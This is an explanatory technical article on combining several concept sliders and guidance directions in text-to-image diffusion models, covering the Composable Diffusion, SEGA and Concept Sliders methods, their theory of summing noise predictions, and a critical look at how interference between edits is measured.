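# Combining several concept sliders and semantic directions in diffusion image models

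## How directions are added to a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt, starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Prompts give only coarse control, because a small change of wording can change the whole picture. For example, adding "slightly older" to the description of a woman in a café may produce a different woman in a different café. Researchers have therefore looked for *directions*, which are changes to some quantity inside the model that raise or lower one attribute, such as a person's age or the rust on a car, and ideally leave the rest alone. A direction with a continuous strength setting is a *slider*. Users usually combine several. An older face with a smile and curly hair uses three directions, which act on the same small part of the picture and sometimes interfere with each other.

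### Sampling by repeated denoising

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe in the form that most later image models build on. Training starts by spoiling photographs. Take an image x₀ and an array of Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε

The step number t runs from 1 to T (1,000 in their experiments). A fixed schedule shrinks aₜ and raises bₜ until, at step T, almost nothing of the photograph remains. The network receives xₜ and t and outputs an estimate of the added noise ε. This estimate, written ε(xₜ, t), is called the *noise prediction*, and training penalises the squared difference between it and ε.

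Sampling runs the other way. The program draws an array of pure noise and then repeats one update, from t = T down to 1:

xₜ₋₁ = uₜ [xₜ − vₜ ε(xₜ, t)] + σₜ z

Here uₜ, vₜ and σₜ are constants, and z is a little fresh noise, which the last step leaves out. The early steps largely determine the picture's layout and the later ones its detail, so a direction that switches on late can change a face without changing the layout. Newer samplers need far fewer steps. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, with between 15 and 50 steps.

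The noise prediction has a second reading, and most of the theory of combining directions rests on it. Up to scaling it is the *score*, the gradient of log probability:

ε(xₜ, t) ≈ −bₜ ∇ log p(xₜ)

Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the array towards more probable images. Gradients can be added, which is a reason to add noise predictions too, but what holds for exact scores may hold only approximately for a trained model. Ho and Salimans (2022) warn in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the prediction comes from an unconstrained neural network and need not be the gradient of any function.

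In Stable Diffusion and its relatives, x is a latent, an array smaller than the image's array of pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder to compress images into latents, then did all the denoising on the latents and decoded only the final result. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the *text embedding*. The denoising network is a U-Net, which narrows towards the middle and widens again. In its cross-attention layers, every location of the image takes a weighted average of information from the text embedding's vectors.

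### Guidance

With a prompt c as an extra input, the noise prediction becomes ε(x, c). (The step number drops out of the notation from here on.) Ho and Salimans wanted a way to make the condition count for more, and their answer was to train one network for two jobs. During training they randomly removed the condition, so that the network also learned an unprompted prediction, ε(x, ∅). At each sampling step they ran it twice, with and without the condition, and scaled the difference:

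ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + s [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the result moves past the prompted prediction, further from the unprompted one. This method is called classifier-free guidance, and Lee and Pak's runs used it at a scale of 7.5. (Ho and Salimans use w = s − 1 as their strength.) The bracketed term is already a direction in the sense used here. If c is "an old person", for example, it points towards age.

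Increasing the scale s has drawbacks even with a single direction. Ho and Salimans tested different scales on small ImageNet pictures, using class labels in place of prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images lies from real ones (lower is better), was 1.55 at s = 1.1, 12.6 at s = 2 and 26.2 at s = 5. Over the same range, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images with confidence, rose from 66 to 260. The pictures became more recognisable but less varied, and strongly guided samples had saturated colours.

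### Changing the weights

Guidance leaves the network as it is and works on its output. The other common way of making a direction is to alter the weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheap way to do this for language models. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Ordinary retraining would change all d × k entries. They froze W₀ and trained two thin matrices instead, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. The layer then uses

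W = W₀ + αBA

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and r = 4, the adapter has 8,000 parameters, compared with one million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B. Because BA has the same shape as W₀, users can add it to the weights before running the model, with no extra computation per image, and subtract it afterwards.

Hu and colleagues set the factor in front of BA to a constant and did not tune it. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained one LoRA adapter per attribute and let the user adjust this factor, α, without retraining. For an age slider, setting α to zero returns the original model, a larger value makes the person older, and a negative value makes them younger.

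### Four places to add, and what "adding two" means in each

Two adapters on the same weight matrix change it to W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂. For any fixed input to that layer, their contributions to the output add exactly, but their effects on the image do not, because nonlinear functions sit between the layers. Adapters in earlier layers also change the inputs to deeper layers, so the second adapter works on inputs that it did not receive in training. Stacking adapters takes little extra compute, since the program can merge them all and run the network the same number of times as before.

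Noise predictions add outside the network. Each attribute gets its own prompt, c₁ and c₂, and the program computes

ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + s [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)] + s₁ [ε(x, c₁) − ε(x, ∅)] + s₂ [ε(x, c₂) − ε(x, ∅)]

*SEGA* (2023), a method for editing images by guidance, sets most entries of each difference to zero and then uses a weighted sum of this kind. Within one step, the directions add exactly, regardless of how the network works internally. They interact at the next step, because it starts from an x that both have changed. Each extra attribute also requires another run of the network at every step.

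A direction in the text embedding is a vector added to one or more of the vectors that represent the prompt. A user can add two directions to the same word's vector or to different words' vectors. The model then applies cross-attention, whose weights at each image location must sum to one, so a higher weight on one word means less total weight on the others. Two directions can therefore affect each other even when they are added to different words' vectors.

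The last place is the network's internal activations, the arrays that one layer passes to the next. Researchers have often chosen the narrow middle of the U-Net, which they call h-space. Adding two means adding both vectors to the same array during the same run, and everything downstream then processes the sum. (A steering vector in a language model is the same operation on a different network.)

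### Attribute bleed and quality collapse

*Interference* is any effect that one direction has on the result of another. Its best-known form is *attribute bleed*, in which changing one attribute also changes another. For example, raising a woman's age might also remove her smile or turn her into a man. The resulting picture looks fine on its own. *Quality collapse* is damage to the picture itself, such as fused fingers, smeared textures or an incoherent scene, though all the requested attributes may still be present.

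Bleed occurs when the directions for two attributes are not perpendicular. Let a be the direction for age and m the direction for smile, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. Suppose that the amount of each attribute in an image is the projection onto its direction. Adding 2a raises age by 2, as intended, but also raises smile by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, even though the smile slider has not moved.

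If the user pushes the age and smile sliders up by 2 each, both attributes rise by 2.6. If the user sets age to +2 and smile to −2 to get an older and more solemn face, each attribute moves by only 1.4 because the directions partly cancel. A user who knows how much the directions overlap can correct for this by adding 2.20a − 0.66m, where a is the age direction and m is the smile direction. This raises age by 2 and leaves smile unchanged.

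The same sketch suggests a possible cause of collapse. Adding 2a moves the model's state a distance of 2, and adding 2a + 2m moves it about 3.2. If the two directions were at right angles, they would not bleed into each other, but the state would still move about 2.8. Removing overlap therefore stops the bleed but leaves most of the distance. The picture may break because the model's state is too far from the states it was trained on, though the sketch cannot prove this.

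Real networks are nonlinear, so two adapters that are orthogonal in weight space can still interfere with each other in the image. Even on its own, a direction may change a second attribute if the model learned from its training images that the two go together. When Gandikota and colleagues defined age by a single pair of prompts, the direction sometimes changed race or gender as well.

### What the measures catch and what they miss

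Most tests compare two images made from the same prompt and the same starting noise, one with the direction and one without.

*CLIP score change* is used to check whether an edit took effect. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between an image and a text in that space, usually multiplied by 100. Gandikota and colleagues score the original and edited images against a text describing the desired edit, and report the difference. Changes to anything the text leaves out, including the person's identity, can go undetected. The values also can't be compared across attributes. Their sliders gained 7.60 for "rusty" and 1.56 for the sky, but this does not mean the rust slider works five times as well. Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP text encoder to process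 prompts, so the metric may share some of the model's errors.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how much an edit changed an image. It runs the original and edited images through a network trained on another visual task, typically classification, and takes the differences between their features at several layers. It then weights these differences, averages them over the image and sums them across layers. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, fitted the weights to human choices about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. They kept the patches small, at 64 pixels wide, so that people would judge low-level similarity rather than meaning. A low LPIPS is good only if the edit also worked, since a slider that does nothing scores zero. A high LPIPS may reflect a change the user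 wanted. Gandikota and colleagues' slider for a cluttered room, for example, had a high LPIPS because adding clutter changes much of the image.

The *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs. It extracts features from both sets with a classification network, Inception-v3, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the summaries. FID cannot score a single image, and it combines realism and variety in one number. It also depends on the choice of photographs. Lee and Pak raised the number of denoising steps, which generally improves the images, and measured FID against six reference sets. FID improved with two sets of faces but got worse with three broad collections, COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. They therefore recommend concentrated sets such as faces, but *When Are Two Scores Better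 Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work in which FID underrated diffusion models on FFHQ, a standard set of portraits. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) tested 41 models with over 1,000 paid participants, who found the diffusion models' images the most realistic, while FID ranked those models lower.

FID is especially hard to interpret for sliders, because a direction that ages everybody is meant to shift the whole set of images. Gandikota and colleagues built a "repair" slider to reduce warped objects and blur. Raters found its images more realistic in about 80 percent of 250 pairs, yet FID improved when the slider was moved the other way, towards distortion. *SEGA* reports that FID against FFHQ improved from 117.73 for unedited faces to 59.86 after editing, which it attributes to the edits removing artefacts. Sample size may also have contributed, because small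 sets inflate FID and the unedited set came from only 250 faces, whereas Ho and Salimans used 50,000 samples per setting. Ten edits per face would make the edited set larger, which would lower its FID even if the images were no better.

*Attribute classifiers* are well suited to measuring bleed. A network labels attributes such as gender, glasses and age group in each image before and after the edit, and the experimenter counts the labels that changed when they should not have. *Concept Sliders* reports an interference rate of this kind, the share of images whose race or gender changed when age was edited. For one slider, Gandikota and colleagues measured the attribute directly, using a face parser to find the area of the eyes. These tools detect only the attributes they were built to detect. Yes-or-no labels also miss partial changes, and a classifier trained on clean photographs may label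 a badly distorted face with high confidence.

*Human ratings* come closest to measuring what users care about, but they are the most expensive, so the samples are small. The results depend on the question, since asking "Is this person wearing glasses?" doesn't show whether adding the glasses also made the face look older. They also depend on the raters. In *SEGA*'s study of ten facial attributes, edits succeeded 95 percent of the time overall but only 82.7 percent for "bangs", where annotators also agreed least. Correspondence with some of the workers suggested that many non-native English speakers did not know the word. The success rates also exclude images on which no majority of annotators agreed.

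*Vision-language models*, which take an image and a question and answer in text, now often replace human raters. They can grade any attribute that can be described in words, across thousands of images, and can also check attributes that should not have changed. However, their grades can shift with the wording of the question, and they easily miss the small differences of degree that sliders are meant to produce. Without a check against human ratings of the same images, a high grade mainly shows that one model scores another's output highly.

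## Composable Diffusion: adding noise predictions

*Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses probability theory to derive a rule for adding the noise predictions of several concepts. The method needs no extra training if the model already supports classifier-free guidance. The later papers on SEGA and concept sliders both compare their methods with it.

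### From a product of distributions to a sum

Suppose a user wants an image x that meets n conditions c₁ to cₙ at once, such as "smiling" and "wearing glasses". By Bayes' rule,

p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) p(c₁, …, cₙ | x)

The last factor is the probability that all the labels apply to a given image. Liu and colleagues assume that the labels are conditionally independent given the image, so this factor splits into p(c₁ | x) × … × p(cₙ | x). Bayes' rule makes each piece proportional to p(x | cᵢ) / p(x), and so

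p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) ∏ᵢ [p(x | cᵢ) / p(x)]

Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this product into a sum of scores, and therefore of noise predictions:

ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + Σᵢ sᵢ [ε(x, cᵢ) − ε(x, ∅)]

The derivation sets every weight sᵢ to 1, but Liu and colleagues let the user choose the weights. A larger sᵢ raises that condition's ratio to a higher power. With one condition, the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance. To exclude a concept from the image, Liu and colleagues subtract its prediction from the prediction for a wanted concept and add the scaled difference to ε(x, ∅). *Steer Away From Mode Collisions* (2025) objects to the free choice of weights because, by its analysis, a mixture of conditional predictions matches a coherent joint model only if their weights sum to one.

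The independence assumption is that, once the image is known, one label adds no information about the other. Smiles and glasses may well be correlated across the people in the training photographs without violating it. The assumption holds for a clean photograph, where both attributes are visible, but often fails for the noisy arrays the sampler works on.

### Accuracy with one, two and three conditions

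Liu and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets. CLEVR contains computer-drawn scenes with one to five simple solids, and each condition fixes the position of one object. Relational CLEVR has conditions such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder". For the portraits in FFHQ, the conditions were smile, glasses and gender. During training, the model received only one condition per image, so every combination was new to it. They then generated 5,000 images per setting, and a classifier checked whether each image met all its conditions. The percentages of images that passed were:

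| Conditions from | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 86.42 | 59.20 | 31.36 |
| Object relations | 60.40 | 21.84 | 2.80 |
| Face attributes | 99.26 | 92.68 | 68.86 |

Some decline is inevitable, because each added condition is another chance to fail. But if the conditions failed independently at the single-condition rate, three positions would succeed 65 percent of the time and three face attributes 98 percent. The measured figures are far lower, so either the conditions interfere with each other or the combinations are harder for some other reason, such as being rare in the training data.

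For object positions, the Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 29.29 with one condition to 10.51 with three, even though accuracy fell by 55 points. This is probably because scenes with several objects look more like the training set, whether or not the objects are in the requested places.

On faces, summing was much more accurate than GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model that Liu and colleagues retrained on the same data and used without summing. GLIDE was 48.68 percent accurate with two attributes and 27.24 percent with three. LACE, an earlier method that steers a different kind of image generator with classifiers, was more accurate than summing, reaching 80.88 percent with three attributes, but its images were further from real photographs (an FID of 34.64 against 16.95).

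For free-text prompts, Liu and colleagues give examples instead of counts. Adding the noise predictions for "a pink sky in the horizon", "a sailboat at the sea" and "overwater bungalows" produced an image that included the bungalows, which GLIDE had left out when given one long sentence. Other sums merged the concepts. "A dog" plus "the sky" gave a dog-shaped cloud, and a bird plus a flower gave one object with the bird's shape and the flower's colours. Such failures usually happened when both objects belonged in the centre of the image.

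### The error at intermediate noise levels

Summing noise predictions is itself one cause of failure. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the sampler needs the score of the *noised product*, the distribution obtained by multiplying the clean distributions and then adding noise. Each noise prediction belongs to a distribution that already has noise in it, so summing the predictions corresponds to multiplying after adding noise, which gives a different result.

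The difference is easier to see with a single number in place of an image. Two normal distributions with variance 1, one centred on −1 and the other on 1, have a product proportional to exp(−x²), which is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 gives a variance of 1.5, so the correct score is −x/1.5.

Adding the noise before combining the distributions leaves each centre unchanged and raises each variance to 2, so the scores are −(x + 1)/2 and −(x − 1)/2. Their sum is −x, the score of a normal distribution with variance 1. At this noise level, the summed score pulls x towards zero 1.5 times as strongly as the correct score does.

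The gap closes as the noise goes to zero, but too late to correct the samples. If the sampler uses the summed score, starts from very strong noise and takes very small random steps, it produces samples with variance 1/3 instead of the product's 1/2.

Liu and colleagues' rule also includes the unprompted prediction, and its coefficients always sum to one. With two conditions at weight 1, for example, they are 1, 1 and −1. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the coefficients sum to one, the combined prediction is right for the clean image and for pure noise. In between, it is generally wrong, and the error can be large. The paper proves that for centred normal distributions (under a mild condition on their covariances), the deterministic version of the sampler multiplies variances where it should combine their inverses. If distributions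 with variances 0.1 and 10 each have weight ½, the correct variance is about 0.2, but the sampler produces 1.

The same error looks like a failure of conditional independence. Without the assumption, the exact score of p(x | c₁, c₂) has one more term, the gradient of

log [p(c₁, c₂ | x) / (p(c₁ | x) p(c₂ | x))]

*CFGComposer* (2026), which combines audio and text to generate motion, calls this gradient the copula score and notes that a product of separate conditionals cannot represent it. The gradient is zero for a clean portrait. But when x is so noisy that the face could be anyone's, the labels can be dependent given x. If older people in the training data wear glasses more often, learning that this person wears glasses makes old age more likely. The sum of noise predictions leaves out this dependence.

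### Extra sampling steps

To fix this, Du and colleagues keep the summed score and change the sampler. At each noise level, the summed score is the correct score for the product of the noised distributions. In the example above, this product is a normal distribution with variance 1.0 at noise variance 1 and 0.5 at noise variance 0. The sequence of products ends at the right distribution, but ordinary denoising steps don't follow it.

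The remedy is to stop at each noise level and take several steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that wander through a distribution until the current point is a fair sample from it. The simplest version, Langevin dynamics, repeats

x ← x + (η/2) × (summed score) + √η z

where η is a small step size and z is fresh noise. After a few repetitions, the sampler moves down to the next noise level. In existing code this amounts to running the denoising update several times at the same level, with slightly more added noise. A second version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), gives x momentum so that it covers more ground.

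Both are inexact with finite steps. The standard fix is to accept or reject each proposed move based on how probable the new point is, which requires the log probability as well as its gradient. Du and colleagues therefore also trained a network that outputs a log probability up to a constant, with the noise prediction as its derivative, but this doubles memory and computation.

They tested the samplers on 200,000 CLEVR-style images of cubes, again with one position per condition. All samplers used the same number of network evaluations for a given number of cubes. The percentages of images with every cube in the right place were:

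| Sampler | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | 70.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 57.4 |
| Langevin steps | 75.0 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| HMC steps | 79.1 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| HMC with accept/reject, log-probability network | 91.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

The extra steps help at every number of cubes, but much of the benefit must come from better sampling in general rather than from correcting composition error. HMC steps add 8.3 points even with one cube, where there is nothing to combine and the formula is exact, and 4.9 points with five. A two-dimensional test with known distributions gives clearer evidence that the steps also correct composition error. The samples' average log-likelihood under the true product rose from −6.47 with ordinary denoising to 1.79 with Langevin steps, while an ordinary sampler using the same amount of computation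 reached −2.92.

The first row of the table also makes it harder to say how many conditions the method can take. That row is for ordinary denoising, which Du and colleagues describe as exactly Liu and colleagues' approach. It placed three cubes correctly in 66.3 percent of images, while Liu and colleagues had 31.36 percent for three objects. The two groups used different training sets, image sizes and networks, which evidently matter as much as the number of conditions.

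Du and colleagues report that the extra steps can make sampling take five times as long as usual. The extra steps also fail when the distributions do not overlap at all, because the product then has no region of high probability to find. *CMAD* (2026) replaces the product with an objective that the combined output should minimise.

### When adding is exactly right

In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) studied when summing noise predictions without correction provably works. They needed a definition of success other than the product formula, which gives zero probability to any image that one of the conditions rules out. For example, if one model generates only images with a single object at the lower left and another only images with a single object at the upper right, both rule out an image with two objects, even though that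 is what the user wants.

A *projective composition* preserves chosen features of each distribution it combines. For each distribution pᵢ, a function Πᵢ extracts some features from an image, such as the pixels in one corner or the painting style. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition if Πᵢ(x) has the same distribution under p̂ as under pᵢ, for every i. In a projective composition of "my dog" and "oil painting", the subjects match those of the first model and the styles match those of the second.

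The sum achieves this when the distributions are what Bradley and colleagues call factorized conditionals. Let p_b be a background distribution, and split the pixels into separate blocks, one for each condition and one for the rest. The requirements are that

- the blocks are independent of each other under p_b, and
- each pᵢ is the same as p_b except that it overwrites block i, independently of everything outside the block.

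The proof relies on diffusion adding noise to each pixel separately, so the noised distributions still split along the same blocks. Inside block i, every other condition matches the background, so its difference term is zero. Adding condition i's difference to the background prediction therefore gives condition i's own prediction. Ordinary denoising then samples from the right distribution without needing to know where the blocks are. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proves that, under a closely related definition, a distribution has this structure if and only if the score at each pixel of block i depends only on condition i and on the pixels of that block.

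The choice of background, the prediction that is subtracted, matters more than the earlier work suggests. Liu and colleagues use the unprompted prediction, which describes an average over all training images. Bradley and colleagues trained models on single objects at nine fixed locations and tried to combine up to nine. The sum placed several objects correctly when the background was an empty scene, but then the images degraded, probably because shadows and overlaps mean the objects are not independent. It failed entirely when the background was the unprompted prediction, often drawing no objects.

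They show why with a small calculation. Suppose there are n conditions, and condition i sets entry i of a list to 1 and the other n − 1 entries to 0. With an all-zero background, the most probable combination of all n conditions has a 1 in every entry, as intended. If the background is instead the average of the conditions, each entry is only 1/n. The unprompted prediction already contains a share of each condition, and the formula subtracts that share repeatedly.

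Adding noise predictions works better when training images are cluttered. If every image has one specified object and several random ones, the average image looks much like a background with independent clutter. After training on scenes of one to five objects, Bradley and colleagues combined more than five in this way, though with artefacts at high counts. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues' method works as well as it does.

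### Combinations that are rare in training

All of this theory assumes that the network's noise predictions are correct. Soiffer and colleagues studied incorrect predictions, and their results are much less favourable to corrected samplers. They tested Feynman-Kac correctors, which run K samples in parallel, track how far the summed score has moved each one off target, and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones.

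A two-dimensional test made it possible to compare learned scores with exact ones, using the sliced Wasserstein distance between the samples and the true combination (lower is better). When the conditions overlapped and the combination was rare in the training data, correction with exact scores matched the theory, with the distance falling from 0.64 with one sample to 0.08 with 256. With scores learned from 10,000 examples, the same correction raised the distance from 0.85 to 2.83 because it used the network's errors as if they were real information. When the combination was common in training, correction reduced the distance modestly, from 0.096 to 0.075 with K = 16.

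They then repeated the comparison with pictures of rooms, using two pairs of conditions. A couch and a framed painting normally occupy separate parts of the image, while a couch and a coffee table need the same floor space. In the first experiment, where a quarter of the background images contained both objects, the plain sum drew the couch and painting correctly with occasional omissions, but it often failed to draw both the couch and the table and warped the results. Correction with 16 parallel samples fixed both pairs.

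In the second experiment, fewer than 2 percent of the background images contained both objects. Couch and painting sometimes appeared together, but couch and table never did, and the warping was severe. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in such settings no sampling method can efficiently repair a standard conditional diffusion model. The evidence from the rooms consists of sample images without success rates, so it supports the ordering of the four cases better than it supports the conjecture.

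### Attributes that share the same pixels

Age, a smile and glasses all change the same face, so the guarantee for separate blocks of pixels doesn't apply to them. Bradley and colleagues show that a similar guarantee holds if some invertible transformation turns images into a list of features and each condition overwrites its own block of features. The combined distribution is then correct at zero noise, even if nobody knows the transformation. Soiffer and colleagues relate this kind of structure to causal separability, the condition that two concepts affect separable parts of the image.

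A combination that is correct at zero noise can still be hard to sample. Ordinary denoising provably samples it if the transformation is a rotation or reflection, because these leave the distribution of Gaussian noise unchanged. Under other transformations, noise that was independent between pixels may become dependent between features, in which case the error at intermediate noise levels returns.

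Bradley and colleagues tested combinations of coloured objects, where the concepts affect the same pixels. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. They combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta, whose blue channels resemble the background's, but not with red, green, brown or grey. A linear transformation can separate any of these pairs, so in theory the right distribution exists in every case. In the failed cases, the sampler couldn't reach it, and neither could samplers that take extra corrective steps. One possible reason is that the combined distribution can change abruptly between neighbouring noise levels even when each component distribution changes smoothly.

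Facial attributes that control separate, perpendicular features should therefore add cleanly, even though they share pixels. Attributes that overlap should distort each other's results, especially in combinations the network has rarely seen. If two attributes set the same feature to different values, the image cannot satisfy both. Bradley and colleagues got a strange result when they added "photo of a dog" to "photo of a horse", but adding "photo of a dog" to "photo, with red hat" worked.

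These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a combination that breaks them may still work. Checking that the difference terms are perpendicular is not enough, because factorized conditionals always have perpendicular terms, but such terms can also occur without the independence that the proof needs. The drop from 99 to 69 percent that Liu and colleagues report on faces fits the prediction, but their experiment cannot distinguish the effect of overlap from that of rare combinations or poorly chosen weights.

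Applying sᵢ to the whole image is a weakness even when each condition's prediction is perfect for its own attribute. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) considers one model that predicts shapes well and another that predicts colours well. The shape model's predictions about colour are arbitrary, but a single weight includes them everywhere, and no choice of such weights can restrict each model to the attribute it predicts well. The paper instead uses a separate set of weights for each factor. SEGA varies the weight across the image more simply, by setting most entries of each difference to zero.

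## Semantic guidance: four edits at once

SEGA (semantic guidance) adds noise predictions much as Liu and colleagues do, but first sets most of each edit's contribution to zero. Edits that each change only a few values should rarely change the same ones, so *SEGA* claims that several edits can be applied together without interfering. It tests this claim by asking people to rate faces that received four edits at once.

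### From a phrase to a masked edit

The user writes a main prompt and a short phrase for each edit, such as "glasses". At every sampling step, the network makes one prediction without a prompt, one with the main prompt and one for each phrase, so four edits take six runs. For an edit phrase eᵢ, the program computes the usual guidance difference

ψᵢ = ε(x, eᵢ) − ε(x, ∅)

and flips its sign if the user wants to remove the attribute. It then ranks the entries of ψᵢ by absolute size, keeps those at or above a chosen percentile λ and multiplies them by a strength sᵢ:

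γᵢ = sᵢψᵢ where |ψᵢ| is at or above its λ-th percentile, and 0 elsewhere

At λ = 0.95, 5 percent of the entries survive. SEGA found by trial that 1 to 5 percent is enough for most edits. A change of artistic style affects the whole picture and needs about 10 percent. In a plot for "glasses", the surviving entries lay mostly where the glasses appeared. The mask therefore selects part of the image without the user drawing anything, and the program recomputes it at every step.

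Two more settings control timing. A *warm-up* period holds an edit back for the first few steps, so that the picture's layout can settle. The SEGA team suggests 15 steps or more for changes of detail and as few as 5 for changes of composition. *Momentum* keeps a running average of past edits,

ν ← βν + (1 − β)γ

and adds a fraction of it to the current edit, which speeds up entries that keep moving the same way. The full prediction is

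ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + s [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)] + Σᵢ gᵢγᵢ + s_m ν

where gᵢ is the weight of edit i, set to zero during its warm-up. All the edits feed one shared average ν, which builds up from the start but takes effect only after every warm-up has ended.

The method first appeared in *The Stable Artist* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2022), which used a fixed cut-off instead of a percentile, so the number of surviving entries could vary from edit to edit. The weights also had to sum to one, so each added edit weakened the others. Brack and colleagues claimed minimal interference, but their evidence was a handful of example pictures. The four-edit example in the team's later code, *semantic image editing*, gives each edit a weight of 1.

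### How much the masks overlap

The latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 64 × 64 locations with four values each, or 16,384 values. A 5 percent mask keeps 819 of them. If two such masks each kept values chosen independently at random, they would share 5 percent of 819, or about 41 values. Two 1 percent masks would keep 164 values each and share about two.

Two edits to the same face should share more values than this, because their masks are not spread at random over the whole latent. If the face filled a quarter of the latent and both 5 percent masks fell at random within it, they would share about 164 values. If both masks fell at random within the same tenth of the latent, such as the area around the mouth, they would share about 410 values, or half of each mask.

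The documentation for *Diffusers*, Hugging Face's popular library of diffusion code, has an example that adds a smile, glasses, curls and a beard. The smile's mask keeps 1 percent of the values, the glasses' mask 2.5 percent, the curls' mask 7.5 percent and the beard's mask 4 percent. If the masks were placed at random, about 7 of the smile's 164 values would fall inside the beard's mask. The real number is probably much higher, because the beard phrase includes "mustache". The default masks are larger and keep 10 percent of the values. *SEGA* doesn't report a measured overlap for any pair of edits.

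Overlap between masks isn't always a problem, because where two masks share a value, the edits' contributions add and may well agree. Edits whose masks don't overlap can still interact at the next denoising step, as with any sum of noise predictions.

Masking also shortens each edit, which may matter as much as keeping the edits separate. The SEGA paper observes that the entries of ψ roughly follow a normal distribution, in which the largest 5 percent of entries account for about 28 percent of the sum of squares. The masked edit is therefore about 0.53 times as long as the full difference. Four masked edits of equal size with no shared values would together move the prediction 1.06 times as far as one unmasked edit, compared with twice as far for four unmasked edits at right angles. If pictures break because the model's state moves too far from its training data, masking leaves room for more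 edits or stronger ones. The paper does report that strengths above 20 often cause no loss of quality, but it gives no measurements.

### What the raters found

For the main test, the team generated 250 faces from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person" and edited ten attributes. They first tried to label the results with a classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier was over 95 percent accurate on real photographs, but its accuracy on generated faces fell below 20 percent for some attributes, so they paid people to answer questions such as "Is the person wearing glasses?" with yes, no or "cannot tell". Three people labelled each attribute of each image, and two matching answers counted as a consensus.

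They scored each edit only on faces that did not already have the attribute, which left between 135 faces (for beards) and 243 (for glasses). Of the ten single edits, baldness was the hardest to add, succeeding 82.1 percent of the time compared with 95 percent overall. They attribute this to long hair filling much of a portrait and needing a stronger setting.

The team then applied two sets of four edits. Only 55 of the 250 faces lacked all four attributes in the first set, and only 45 in the second. The success rates, in percent, were:

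| Edit | Alone | With three others |
|---|---|---|
| *First set:* glasses | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Smile | 99.3 | 96.4 |
| Curls | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| Beard | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| All four together | | 90.7 |
| *Second set:* no smile | 94.4 | 97.8 |
| Makeup | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| Hat | 99.0 | 88.6 |
| Female | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All four together | | 75.6 |

*SEGA* concludes that the edits do not interfere, since each attribute succeeds about as often when combined with the others as it does alone. It adds that if two of the four edits had excluded each other, the joint success rate would have been zero. This second argument rules out only the most extreme interference, because the joint rate could still be well above zero if two edits spoiled each other in one face out of five.

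### Testing the claim of no interference

According to *SEGA*, the success of several edits together depends only on the joint probability of the individual edits succeeding. If failures were independent and each edit succeeded as often as it does alone, all four edits should succeed on about 93 percent of faces in both sets. The first set comes close at 90.7 percent, but the second is 17 points below that estimate.

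Failed hat edits account for much of the shortfall. The percentages correspond to about 2 failures in 208 faces when the hat was the only edit, and 5 in 44 when it was one of four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 500 comparisons. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the hat is the worst of eight attributes, but the gap is still hard to explain without some interference between edits.

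The joint rates are also too low to fit the separate rates in the same table. In the first set, 3.6 percent of faces failed on the smile and 1.8 percent on the curls. Even if no face failed on both, 94.6 percent should have had all four attributes, but the reported figure is 90.7 percent. In the second set, the separate failures add up to 16 percent, so the joint rate should be at least 84 percent, but the reported figure is 75.6 percent. The rates in each set therefore cannot all describe the same images.

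The percentages also support this. The figure of 90.7 percent matches 49 out of 54 faces but no whole number out of 55, and the hat's 88.6 percent matches 39 out of 44 but no whole number out of 45.

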